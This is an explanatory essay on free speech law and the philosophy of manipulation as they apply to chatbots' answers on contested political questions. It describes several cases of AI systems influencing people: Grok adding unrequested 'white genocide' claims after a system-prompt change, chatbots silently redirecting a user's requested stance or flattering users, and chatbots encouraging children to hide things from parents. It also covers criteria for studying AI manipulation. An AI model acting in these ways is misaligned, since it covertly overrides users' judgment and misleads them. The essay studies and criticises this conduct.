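# Free expression and manipulation in AI chatbots' answers to contested questions

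## How a chatbot comes to answer a question about speech

A chatbot is a product that answers typed or spoken requests in conversation. Well-known examples are ChatGPT (made by OpenAI), Claude (Anthropic), Gemini (Google), Grok (xAI) and the Chinese product DeepSeek. Each runs on a large language model ("model" for short), a system that a company has trained on large amounts of text so that it can produce text. People ask chatbots for recipes and computer code, but also what to think about contested questions, on which informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is in dispute.

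That last use raises concerns about free expression and about manipulation, which means, roughly, influence that bypasses a person's judgment. A chatbot that refuses a question, or answers it from only one side, limits what its users can find out and what they can say with its help. A chatbot that argues well for whatever position it takes may change people's minds in ways they don't notice. Fixing one problem can make the other worse. For example, a company that stops its chatbot from arguing also takes a writing tool away from people with lawful opinions.

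### Four stages that shape an answer

A model starts training as an empty framework. Its developer (the company that trains it) chooses a vast collection of text and runs it through the model. The model predicts the next word from the words before it, and a training program compares the prediction with the real next word and adjusts the model's internal numbers. This process repeats billions of times, according to *"That Violates My Policies"* (Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and colleagues, 2025), a study for The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University.

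That text contained more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in three models whose makers had published it. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled the models' training text and used other models to sort the documents into left-leaning, right-leaning and neutral. More than nine in ten were neutral, and most of those had no political content at all. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every collection, by between 1.7 and 2.6 to one in the text for this first stage. The researchers then gave the models 239 policy statements from European voting-advice tools, each in 72 versions, and compared the models' stances with those in the training text. The two matched closely across eight policy issues (a correlation of 0.88), though a correlation can't show that the text caused the stances. The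 models that sorted the documents also make mistakes. In a test on news articles, they missed left-leaning pieces more often than right-leaning ones, so the true gap may be wider than the measured one.

After this first stage, a model can continue text, but it does not reliably answer questions or stop when it has answered. So the developer puts it through post-training, in which the model learns from example conversations and from scores that reward some answers over others. The developer decides what counts as a good answer, often with human raters who judge samples. Some developers publish the standards they train towards. Anthropic publishes *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company says "directly shapes Claude's behavior", and OpenAI publishes the Model Spec. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), dozens of employees have written parts of the document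 and anyone at the company can propose a change. OpenAI reorganised it around five values in October 2026, though the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the new version much like the old one in philosophy and in practice. Post-training text can also lean politically. For the one model whose post-training text Ceron and colleagues could examine, political documents were rarer than in the first stage but more lopsided, with roughly four to six left-leaning documents for each right-leaning one.

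The model next receives the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that comes before the user's message. The developer writes it for its own chatbot, and a business that builds an application on someone else's model adds its own instructions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) ranked OpenAI's fixed rules first, followed by its system messages, the business customer's instructions, and the user's instructions. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that the 2026 version keeps this division of control. The 2025 text also acknowledged that users may not know the business's instructions exist, and that users' goals may differ from those of the business.

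A few lines in a system prompt can change a chatbot's answers a great deal. Anthropic reports that its system prompt can make a "substantial difference" to Claude's political answers. In May 2025, after a change to its system prompt, Grok began to include unrequested arguments about a "white genocide" in South Africa. Kevin Greene and Jacob Shapiro of Princeton University recount the episode in a chapter of the Future of Free Speech study. OpenAI has promised never to use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. It encourages businesses that build on its models to follow similar principles but does not require them to.

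The last stage is filters, separate programs that check a request or a finished answer and can block it. The developer decides what they look for, sometimes because a law requires it. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) describes automated classifiers that look for signs of election misuse. Web search can also affect an answer. The same document reports that when Anthropic tested two models on questions about the 2026 US midterm elections, they searched the web 92% and 95% of the time, so what a user reads about a candidate depends partly on which pages the search returns.

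### Why no stage gives an unshaped answer

A developer could not reach a neutral answer by removing the later stages, according to comments that three advocacy groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), submitted to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. Without those stages, the developer would still have a model of statistical patterns in a collection of text that somebody chose. Making that model useful requires post-training, which involves judgments about which answers to prefer. The groups had a strong interest in making this argument because they were opposing a government proposal on slanted AI answers, but their description of how companies build these systems is sound.

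*Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (2025) makes the stronger claim that taking some position is unavoidable on any political topic, and that even inaction takes a side. A chatbot that won't discuss hate speech laws, for example, helps people who are content with the current law. The paper also describes ways to approximate neutrality, and this part of the argument matters more in practice. A developer that can't be perfectly neutral can still treat two sides similarly or very differently, and other people can measure which it does.

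The cause of a slanted answer is hard to identify from outside. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues found that none of the eight leading developers they examined had meaningfully disclosed its training data. The slant could come from the training text, the raters, a hidden instruction or a filter, and it could be deliberate or accidental.

### One question, four replies

Suppose a user asks a chatbot, "Should the law ban hate speech?" and then asks for a social media post arguing that it should. Most models that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested were more likely to set out arguments on a controversial topic than to write a Facebook post taking a side, perhaps because a post goes out to an audience. The side the post takes can also matter. Greene and Shapiro found that a GPT model from OpenAI resisted writing posts against free speech principles, and a post in favour of a ban could easily count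 as one.

The chatbot might refuse, saying "I can't help with content about hate speech." A defender of free expression would object, because the user wants to join an ordinary debate about legislation and the developer probably wrote the rule behind the refusal to stop posts that abuse a minority. A critic of manipulation has less to complain about, since the user can see the refusal and go elsewhere. The critic has a stronger complaint if the chatbot refuses only one side, for example by writing a post against a ban but not one for it, because users can see each refusal but not the pattern.

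A second possibility is a balanced survey, which explains that supporters of a ban point to the harm done to targeted groups, while opponents fear that governments will abuse the power. This suits the opening question well, but it evades the request for a post, because the user wanted help with speaking and got a lesson. The defender of free expression may also want to know who decided which positions were respectable enough to include. The critic worries that the balance is only apparent. The most obvious imbalance is giving one side several paragraphs and the other a sentence, and Anthropic marks its models down for this in tests. Bias in the choice of examples, or in which side gets the last word, is much harder to catch, and a balanced format gives readers less reason to be on guard.

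The chatbot may instead write the one-sided post the user requested: "Hate speech drives people out of public life. It's time the law stepped in." The defender of free expression is satisfied as long as someone on the other side can get an equally good post. The critic is concerned about the audience, because people who scroll past the post don't know, as the user does, that a machine wrote it as advocacy on request, and one person could order five hundred versions. Both would object if the chatbot gave the same one-sided case in reply to the opening question, since the user hadn't asked for advocacy. OpenAI makes a similar distinction. Its models should depart from objectivity only on an explicit instruction, which keeps the change "transparent and legible".

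The last reply is a redirected stance. The user asks for a post in favour of a ban and receives a fluent post arguing that a ban would be a mistake, or a weak one calling for "a conversation about online hate". The defender and the critic would probably both rank this reply worst if it comes without a warning. The defender would object that the chatbot has presented someone else's opinion as the user's, and the critic that it is influence the user never asked for and, in a hurry, may not notice. If the chatbot is open about the change ("I'd rather not write that, but here is the opposing case"), the reply is closer to a refusal with an unwanted argument attached.

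The two sets of objections are partly compatible, since both camps would welcome an end to silent redirection. The hard case is the one-sided post, where one person's freedom to speak with a chatbot's help conflicts with other people's interest in not being manipulated.

### Lawful speech, unlawful speech and the three-part test

The posts in this example are all about hate speech law, and none is itself hate speech. A person may lawfully publish either side of that argument in any country with ordinary protection for political debate. Most disputes about chatbots concern lawful but contested speech of this kind. By contrast, Article 20(2) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a 1966 United Nations treaty, requires states to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

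Much speech falls between a policy argument and incitement. The Rabat Plan of Action, a UN guidance document that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues use as a benchmark, distinguishes three levels: speech that is a crime; speech that may justify a civil claim or an administrative penalty; and speech that brings no legal sanction but still raises concerns about tolerance and civility. Under the plan, whether speech is criminal depends on its context, the speaker's status, the intent, the content and form, the reach, and the likelihood of harm. A chatbot usually has poor information about several of these factors, including who the user is and how many people will read the post. National laws also differ. The United States protects expression that many other democracies punish, so a chatbot offered worldwide has no single legal standard to follow.

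Article 19 of the same treaty protects the freedom to "seek, receive and impart information and ideas of all kinds". A state may restrict that freedom only if the restriction passes a three-part test:

1. A law must set out the restriction, clearly enough for people to know what it forbids.
2. The restriction must serve a legitimate aim. The treaty lists the rights or reputations of others, national security, public order, and public health or morals.
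3. The restriction must be necessary for that aim and proportionate to it.

A law against "harmful political content" from chatbots would probably fail the first step, because nobody could tell whether it covered a post about hate speech bans. A ban on all chatbot answers about hate speech could be clear enough to pass that step but still fail the third, because a narrower rule against incitement would serve the same aim.

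The treaty binds only states; companies have a responsibility to respect human rights under non-binding UN principles. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues nevertheless apply the test to developers' usage policies, treating a written policy that is public and detailed as the "law" required by the first step. They admit that nobody yet knows exactly how these standards apply to chatbots, whose exchanges with users are mostly private and interactive.

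The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects speech more strongly but binds only the government. Its free speech clause "constrains governmental actors and protects private actors", the Supreme Court wrote in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019), which Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation quote in their comments. An American whose chatbot refuses to write the post therefore has no First Amendment claim against the company. There could be a First Amendment claim if a federal agency ordered the company to refuse, or threatened it until it did. The Court held in *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963) that official threats can amount to censorship even when they lack the force of law.

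### Why protect speech at all

Philosophers and judges have given three main reasons for protecting speech.

One argument for free expression is that it helps people search for truth. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that a suppressed opinion may be true, or partly true, and that even a false one is useful because it forces people to remember why they believe the opposite. He added that people should hear an opponent's case from those who believe it, not only from their own teachers, who present it with a refutation. A chatbot's balanced survey does not easily meet that standard. Mill's argument also assumes that listeners weigh what they hear. Manipulation threatens the search for truth because it leads people to accept a view for reasons unrelated to its merits.

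Another argument for free speech rests on self-government. Alexander Meiklejohn, an American philosopher, argued in 1948 that citizens who rule themselves must be able to hear every view that bears on their decisions, much as voters do at a town meeting. Whether to ban hate speech is one of those decisions. Ceron and colleagues cite an estimate that roughly one in eight people entitled to vote in the UK may have used a chatbot to help decide how to vote. Manipulation threatens self-government just as censorship does, because voters whose views someone else has covertly shaped are no longer fully making their own decisions.

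The remaining reason is autonomy. In a 1972 article, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that people who think of themselves as autonomous must be free to judge for themselves what to believe, so a government may not silence a speaker merely because listeners might be persuaded of something false. Manipulation damages autonomy most directly, because a person manipulated into a true belief or a wise vote has still lost the chance to judge, even though the search for truth or the election may be no worse for it. But autonomy also counts against heavy-handed protection, because a government that keeps a post from adults for fear it will persuade them has made part of that judgment for them.

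## Whose freedom of expression a chatbot's answer involves

A law dictating how chatbots answer "Should the law ban hate speech?" would restrict somebody's expression, though probably not the chatbot's. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025), Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida noted that a chatbot is not a "person" and so has no protection under the Bill of Rights. In the APA Blog's *Free to Speak, Not to Listen* (2026), Étienne Brown, a philosopher at the University of Ottawa, doubts that chatbots have a moral right to free speech either, since on some accounts only a conscious being can hold moral rights. Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, said on the radio in July 2025 that "Freedom of speech belongs to humans, not to artificial intelligence," according to Index on Censorship's *The ethics of AI-generated content and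 who (or what) is responsible* (2025).

A chatbot, like a book, has no rights of its own. But a government that bans a book wrongs its author and readers, and one that restricts a chatbot's answers might wrong the developer, users who write with the chatbot's help, and users who read its answers. Most of the argument about these groups comes from the United States. If a chatbot's output is protected speech there, the government needs a strong reason to control it. Otherwise, officials could regulate political answers about as freely as they regulate other consumer goods.

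### The developer as speaker

The developer's claim relies on *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a Supreme Court case about Florida and Texas laws that limited how social media companies could moderate users' posts. The argument runs as follows:

1. Choosing which expression to present, and how to arrange it, is itself expression. Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that platforms applying their own guidelines to a feed "are making expressive choices". The Court had already protected the editorial control of newspapers and parade organisers.
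2. Chatbot developers make choices of this kind. Barthold (2026), in *AI and the First Amendment*, points out that they select training data, set goals for the model's behaviour and build filters.
3. A law that overrides those choices therefore interferes with the developer's expression, and the government must justify it.

Corbin Barthold wrote that essay while at TechFreedom, a technology policy think tank. He has since joined NetChoice, the trade association that brought the *Moody* case.

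The precedent is less solid than its supporters suggest. The Court sent both cases back without striking down either law, because NetChoice had challenged the laws in all their applications at once. Writing for the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) concludes in *AI Chatbot Regulation and the First Amendment* that what Kagan wrote about moderation is helpful but not binding. The Florida trial judge has followed it anyway. According to Mike Masnick of the technology blog Techdirt, the judge refused in June 2026 to decide the returned case for either side without a trial but again treated content moderation as protected.

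A harder objection is that nobody at the company intends the particular sentences a chatbot produces. A newspaper editor can read an article before printing it, but no employee sees a chatbot's reply before the user does. Emily Bender and three other AI researchers argued in 2021 that language models stitch words together by probability "without any reference to meaning". Anika Collier Navaroli explains in Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI Have Speech Rights?* how this leads to the view that the output isn't speech at all. In *Moody*, Justice Amy Coney Barrett raised the related question of whether a human being has made an expressive choice when a platform's owners simply tell an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and leave it to determine which posts qualify. She left the question open.

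*Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs?*, an essay from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, replies that courts have never required that a human generate expression at the moment it is uttered, only that the expression be communicative. This argument addresses the legal test better than it addresses the developer's claim, because words can communicate something without expressing the developer's views.

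How far a chatbot's answer counts as the developer's expression depends largely on how specific the developer's decision was. If a company writes a rule that its chatbot should set out both sides of the hate speech question, and trains the model to follow it, people have chosen the structure of the answer, though not its words. That is close to a newspaper's editorial policy. If the chatbot leans towards a ban only because of some accident in its training text, the company has expressed very little, so it has, awkwardly, a weaker free speech claim to that slant than to a deliberate one.

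Étienne Brown also questions whether even deliberate rules express anything. On the standard account, conduct counts as expression only if it is meant to convey a message that an audience would recognise. Few users would see a platform's policy against spam as a message. He thinks training a chatbot to send suicidal users to professional help is at least as expressive as a moderation policy, but he leaves open whether either counts as expression.

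Thayer mainly objects that a chatbot's reply is not a compilation. The platforms in *Moody* gathered other people's posts into what the Court called "a single speech product", while a chatbot composes text for the one person who asked. He relies on a passage in which the Court set apart feeds whose algorithms "respond solely to how users act online". At least one judge has since ruled along these lines. *Judge won't block California's addictive-feeds law* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in August 2026 a California judge refused to block a state law on personalised feeds for minors, reasoning that such feeds are a "mirror" of users' own interests and not free speech.

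But the Court in *Moody* did not rule on those feeds, and a chatbot doesn't respond solely to its user. Its developers' training also shapes its answers, so two chatbots can answer the same question about hate speech differently. Composing new sentences is also closer to ordinary speech than arranging somebody else's posts. Interactivity does not by itself remove protection either. *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011) struck down a California ban on selling violent video games to minors, and the Court held that games communicate ideas through characters, dialogue, plot and the player's interaction with the virtual world. Calvert (2026), in *Speech Technologies Change, But Robust First Amendment Principles Must Not*, calls the decision a "formidable bulwark" for new technologies. The comparison between games and chatbots is weakest on authorship, since people wrote the dialogue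 in the games the Court was considering.

Other critics accept that developers make choices but say that chatbots are products, which governments may require to be safe. Barthold answers that books and films are products too. Thayer prefers to call chatbots interactive services. Neither label helps much in deciding whether free expression is involved, because a newspaper is a product and a lecture is a service. A more useful question is whether a complaint concerns the ideas in the answer or something separate from them, such as a missing age check.

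### The user as speaker

The user's claim to be a speaker is clearest in the request for a social media post supporting a hate speech ban, because the user wants to join a public debate and is using the chatbot much as a politician uses a speechwriter. American law protects the tools of speech as well as speech itself. At a September panel on Capitol Hill, Barthold gave the example of a state that taxes a newspaper's ink and paper but leaves its articles alone (transcript in NetCaucus, 2026). The Supreme Court struck down such a tax in 1983.

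The next premise is that the person using the tool supplies the expression. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE), an American free speech group, defends this premise in *The case for treating adults as adults*. FIRE argues that even a casual question "reflects a user's intent and expressive choice", and that a person decides which responses to keep and share.

The objection about intention applies here too, because a ten-word request can produce a two-hundred-word post containing arguments the user has never considered. But people can adopt words they didn't write, as a politician does by delivering a speechwriter's speech, and a user can do the same by reading the post, agreeing with it and publishing it. This argument is weak for someone who orders five hundred versions and has software post them unread. It is also weak for someone who only asked whether the law should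 ban hate speech, since that person hasn't yet tried to tell anybody anything.

A chatbot also differs from ink because its developer can make it write more readily for one side. Kate Ruane of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, said at the NetCaucus panel that the rights of users and developers are "mutually reinforcing". That is true when a government forbids an answer, because the ban restricts both. But when the developer refuses to write a user's post, their interests conflict, and the user can't invoke the First Amendment against a private company. A law requiring chatbots to help both sides equally would benefit that user by overriding the developer's choice.

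### The user as listener

The listener's claim avoids many of these problems because it doesn't need the chatbot or its developer to be a speaker with rights:

1. The First Amendment protects receiving ideas as well as expressing them. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people confirm to the post office that they wanted foreign political propaganda before they could have it. In *Stanley v. Georgia* (1969), it protected a man's possession of obscene films in his own home.
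2. The right to receive doesn't depend on the sender's rights. The Court in *Lamont* relied on the rights of the people to whom the propaganda was addressed. Barthold's example is Aristotle, who has no First Amendment rights but whose works Americans have a right to read.
3. A chatbot's answer contains information and ideas that its user wants.
4. A government that blocks or rewrites the answer must therefore justify itself to the user.

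Barthold puts this argument ahead of the developer's. He tells readers who dislike technology companies to set the companies' rights aside, because attacks on AI speech are "attacks on *you*". Ruane likewise says the interests at stake belong particularly to users trying to understand the world. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a privacy group, agreed at the panel that government control over information and viewpoints is probably the largest First Amendment danger in this area. But she said much of what developers do in building a chatbot isn't expressive. In her view, courts have to work out which parts are expressive and how the government may still protect people from harm.

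The weak point is the move from the second premise to the third. The old cases show that the sender of a text needs no constitutional rights, but not that the text needs no author, since humans wrote both the propaganda in *Lamont* and the works of Aristotle. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, whom Étienne Brown quotes, says that any restriction on speech needs adequate justification if listeners want to hear it, even when the speaker has no rights, but this still assumes that what they want to hear is speech.

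The best reply is that listeners have a right to hear arguments because they need them to form their own views. Someone deciding whether to support a hate speech ban needs to hear the arguments, and an argument is no better or worse because a machine composed it. This is a good reason to protect the content of a chatbot's answers from official censorship, but a weaker reason to protect everything about how the chatbot delivers them, particularly if the delivery interferes with the listener's judgment. Some lawyers treat such interference as a matter of freedom of thought.

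*Stanley* is also narrower than it sounds, because the decision depended heavily on the privacy of the home. Two years later, in *United States v. Reidel*, the Court upheld a ban on mailing obscene material even to willing adults. Privacy does help chatbot users' case, though, since many of them ask their questions alone. Thayer distinguishes chatbots from the social media in *Packingham v. North Carolina* (2017), where the Court protected access partly because people debate politics there. He argues that a chatbot is "no more a 'modern public square' than a child's diary". The diary is an odd comparison for his purpose, because most people would be more alarmed by officials supervising diaries than public squares.

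Thayer's proposals are modest. He wants user accounts, age verification, parental controls and transparency requirements, and he advises legislators to avoid content-based restrictions. He relies mainly on *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), in which the Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites. He also argues that a chatbot, unlike a librarian, can encourage a child to fall in love with it and to hide things from parents. These proposals and arguments give little support to a law dictating what a chatbot tells an adult about hate speech.

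FIRE is mostly concerned with adults. It opposes extending child-safety rules to their conversations with chatbots, and it opposes lawsuits over the psychological effects of a chatbot's words. The group argues that courts have long refused to hold speakers liable for such effects on people who chose to listen, even when harm seemed foreseeable, as with violent rap lyrics. The comparison with lyrics is strongest for a chatbot that gives everyone roughly the same political argument and weaker for one that adapts to a particular person over months, because a song is the same for every listener.

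### What courts have decided, and what parties have only argued

American courts had given no definitive guidance by July 2026, according to Columbia Journalism Review, and the best-known ruling is preliminary. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of conversations with chatbots on Character.AI, an app that lets users talk to fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies, along with its founders and Google.

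Character Technologies made two First Amendment arguments in its motion to dismiss the case, according to AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*. The first was that nobody could sue over the chatbot's words because they fell into no unprotected category, such as incitement or obscenity. The second was that a win for Garcia would infringe its users' right to "engage in and receive protected speech" (quoted in Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*). Garcia replied that the company had to show an intention behind the words, and that machines have no intentions in the human sense. The company answered that "pure speech" requires no such proof, according to the National Constitution Center's *Lawsuit analyzes First Amendment protection for AI chatbots in civil case*.

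In her ruling of 21 May 2025, Conway accepted a large part of the listener argument. She held that Character Technologies could assert its users' rights, comparing it to a beer vendor whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young male customers. But the company still had to show that the output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage".

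Conway's reasoning was narrower than Garcia's. She agreed with the company that the test for an intended message belongs to cases about conduct, such as flag burning, where a court must decide whether an act is enough like speech. But she still required speech to be expressive, and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech". They had compared the chatbot to video games and social media without explaining how it resembled them. To her, the output seemed more like Barrett's example of owners handing control to an AI tool.

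She also held that the app was a product for Garcia's claims about its design, including the lack of age checks, the lack of a way to report problems, and the human mannerisms programmed into the characters. She excluded claims arising from "ideas or expressions within the app". By that reasoning, someone who sued over a chatbot's one-sided answer about hate speech would have trouble using product liability law, because the complaint would be about ideas.

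Conway declined to decide whether the company's language models are speech, on a motion that required her to assume Garcia's allegations were true. Courthouse News made the ruling sound more final, reporting her as saying that the models are not speech. AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) argued that even declining to decide was a mistake, and FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* called her First Amendment analysis "cursory". FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) also supported the company's request for permission to appeal immediately. The case later settled, as Barthold notes. No appeals court ruled on the question, and one trial judge's ruling doesn't bind other courts.

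The question has since come up in lawsuits against OpenAI. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University. A federal complaint from May 2026 alleges that the accused man, who has pleaded not guilty, asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest. It also alleges that OpenAI should have given ChatGPT a way to alert someone that police might need to investigate, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*.

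OpenAI asked the court in September to dismiss a suit over the shooting. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* describes two ordinary defences, that the company couldn't have known what the gunman planned and that it had no duty to warn. Columbia Journalism Review had reported in July that OpenAI was also claiming speech protection for its chatbot's output. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* reports that a victim's widow told the court in October that OpenAI can't use the First Amendment as a defence. No ruling on these arguments had been reported by early December 2026.

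Reese Gourley, who survived the FSU shooting, is also suing OpenAI, according to *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI* (Cross, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general announced separate suits against the company on 14 October, and that private plaintiffs filed five complaints around the same time.

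A judge in the Florida State case may never rule on the First Amendment, because a finding that OpenAI had no duty to warn could end the suit first. If the judge does, the ruling may have little bearing on political answers. Ruane pointed out that the First Amendment has always had limits, and a court could easily treat help with planning a crime differently from an argument about legislation.

### Two readings of the right to information

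Even a clear ruling that chatbot answers are speech would not settle what the listener's right requires of the state. Étienne Brown addresses this question using the work of another philosopher, Rubén Marciel, who bases the right to information on two interests. Citizens need to be well informed to advance their own political views, and they need their fellow citizens to be well informed because badly informed people may support harmful or unjust policies.

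Those interests support two different rules. Under a hands-off rule, the state respects the right by leaving information alone and letting people choose among sources. Under a protective rule, the state may have a duty to improve the information citizens receive, for example by requiring private media to present different views fairly. The wording of Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects receiving information "without interference by public authority", fits the hands-off rule better.

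Suppose a law required any chatbot asked "Should the law ban hate speech?" to give the main arguments on both sides. Étienne Brown considers a similar law, which would keep chatbots off the market unless their developers could show that they were unbiased and reflected diverse viewpoints. He concludes that, on the hands-off reading, this law would plainly violate freedom of expression, because users couldn't get the information they are looking for. They couldn't buy, for example, a civil rights group's chatbot that argued for a ban on hate speech, or a chatbot from free speech campaigners that argued against one.

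That verdict depends on how broad the law is. If it covered only the opening question, and users could then ask for the strongest case on one side, it would withhold very little from them. The developer would have a stronger complaint than the user, since the government would be dictating what the developer's chatbot says. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), the Supreme Court struck down a Florida law that made newspapers print replies from political candidates they had criticised.

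The protective reading makes the law look permissible, and possibly required. My neighbour will also vote for politicians who support or oppose a ban, so I have an interest in what my neighbour's chatbot says. In *Red Lion Broadcasting v. FCC* (1969), the US Supreme Court upheld a similar rule, which required broadcasters to cover public issues fairly, and put the rights of viewers and listeners above those of broadcasters. But the Court's reason was that there were too few frequencies for everyone who wanted one, and the FCC abandoned the requirement in 1987. Chatbots have no such physical limit, even if a handful of companies run the best-known ones.

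A state's duty to improve information also doesn't mean that balance would improve it. Someone would have to decide which arguments count as the main ones, and whether "ban only incitement to violence" is a third side or a version of one of the other two. On this question, the decision would fall to a government that may have its own hate speech bill to pass. Barthold advises people to imagine such powers in the hands of their enemies, and the same worry applies to the Federal Trade Commission's proposal on slanted AI answers. Under the three-part test in human rights law, the state would also have to show that a lighter measure, such as making developers publish their instructions on political topics, wouldn't be enough.

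Étienne Brown concludes that the right to free expression, which people invoke against regulating chatbots, might require regulation. The hands-off and protective readings of that right conflict mainly over laws that add information. A law forbidding chatbots to give the case against a hate speech ban would violate the right on the hands-off reading, and it should do so on the protective reading too, since citizens would know less about a decision they have to make.

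They conflict again if the balance requirement extends to the social media post. The protective reading gives some support for extending it, because the people who see the post are fellow citizens who ought to be well informed. But the user asked for help with advocacy, and the law would put the opposing case into the user's own message. The same reasoning would let the state require people handing out leaflets to print the other side's arguments on the back.

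## What counts as manipulation

A chatbot could set out both sides of the hate speech question and still manipulate its user, for example by praising whichever view the user already holds. It could also argue openly for one side without manipulating anyone. A definition of manipulation therefore has to concern how an answer influences people, whichever side it takes. Philosophers define manipulation in several ways, and whether an ordinary chatbot answer counts as manipulative can depend on the definition.

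The choice of definition has practical consequences. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) compares definitions to searchlights, since each reveals some practices and leaves others in the dark. A company that defines manipulation as hidden influence may publish its chatbot's instructions and consider the problem solved, while one that defines it as pressure will look for nagging and guilt trips, which don't need to be hidden to work.

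### Persuasion, deception, coercion and bias

Persuasion is any attempt to change what someone believes or does by communicating with them. It includes manipulation, but also rational persuasion, which relies on relevant facts and sound reasons. A chatbot persuades rationally if it argues against a hate speech ban by describing real prosecutions under a similar law abroad and explaining why the same could happen at home.

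Deception means causing a false belief. The chatbot would deceive its user by inventing a prosecution, but true statements can mislead too. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who talks about real, recent plane crashes to keep another person from flying. The paper treats deception as a special case of manipulation, because people can also manipulate someone without creating a false belief, for example by playing on their guilt.

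Coercion leaves a person with only one acceptable option. Someone who hands over a wallet at gunpoint understands the situation and makes a rational choice. A chatbot that only produces text has little coercive power, but Carroll and colleagues suggest that a search engine could have such power over people who depend on it if it hides some results. A chatbot's refusals would raise the same concern in a country that permits only one chatbot.

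Bias is a lean in one direction across many answers, whether deliberate or accidental. It doesn't always involve manipulation, since a biased answer can still persuade rationally. A chatbot can also manipulate without any overall lean if it flatters conservatives and progressives alike.

### Hidden influence, trickery and bypassed reason

The best-known account comes from Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, who wrote in 2019 that "manipulation is hidden influence". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) quotes their explanation that the target isn't aware of the influence and couldn't easily become aware of it. People who don't know that someone is trying to sway them can't take that into account, so they lose part of the authorship of their own decisions.

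Guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure don't fit this account well, because the target usually notices them. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, conclude that covertness is a good proxy for manipulation but fails in such cases. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum reply that an open guilt trip isn't manipulation at all. In their view, a target who can't resist it is coerced, and one who can resist but gives in has simply acted on bad reasons. This reply is consistent, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily call manipulation.

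The account also has to specify what must be hidden. Klenk lists three candidates: the intended outcome, the psychological mechanism, and how the influence was produced. The last would make every unlabelled AI text manipulative. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum give a better answer, that a hidden influence defeats assumptions people can normally rely on. Smokers who see a graphic warning on a packet can guess who put it there and why. They would rightly feel manipulated if they learned that the alcohol industry had paid for the warning to win customers.

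Noggle (1996), in *Manipulative Actions*, starts from the idea of leading someone astray. Robert Noggle, who also wrote the encyclopedia entry, describes three psychological "levers", each with an ideal setting:

- Beliefs should be true, and people should attend to the ones that are relevant.
- Desires should match what people think they have reason to do.
- Emotions should suit the situation and draw attention to what matters in it.

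Manipulation is the attempt to move someone's beliefs, desires or emotions away from what they should be. Iago manipulates Othello by distracting him with red herrings and by making him jealous. A charity manipulates donors if it deliberately leaves out how much of their money goes to salaries.

The ideals in question are the ones the influencer accepts. Noggle compares manipulation to lying, since a person who sincerely says something false hasn't lied. A campaigner who makes an emotional plea for a hate speech ban, and thinks the emotion fits the facts, is therefore not manipulating anyone. Neither is a sincere racist who stirs up fear, though Noggle would condemn him for the racism. This account gives honest advocates considerable freedom, but it makes manipulation very hard to prove. Noggle himself thought manipulation a poor candidate for punishment because outsiders can rarely know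 what an influencer believes.

Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses reason. Taken literally, this covers subliminal advertising (if it worked as people imagine) but almost nothing in a conversation. If it means any influence other than reasons, it covers too much, such as the encyclopedia entry's example of dressing up for a job interview, which is hardly manipulative. Massimo Renzo avoids both problems by arguing that manipulators use a person's reasoning against itself, so that the person responds badly to the reasons they have. His account suits chatbots better, because a chatbot that changes someone's mind usually does so by giving them something to think about.

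### Criteria for AI systems

Carroll and colleagues set out four criteria for studying manipulation by AI:

- **Incentive:** influencing people increases the reward that the system receives in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective.
- **Covertness:** people are unaware of how the system is trying to change their behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
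- **Harm:** on one proposal, people end up worse off than they would have been without the system's action.

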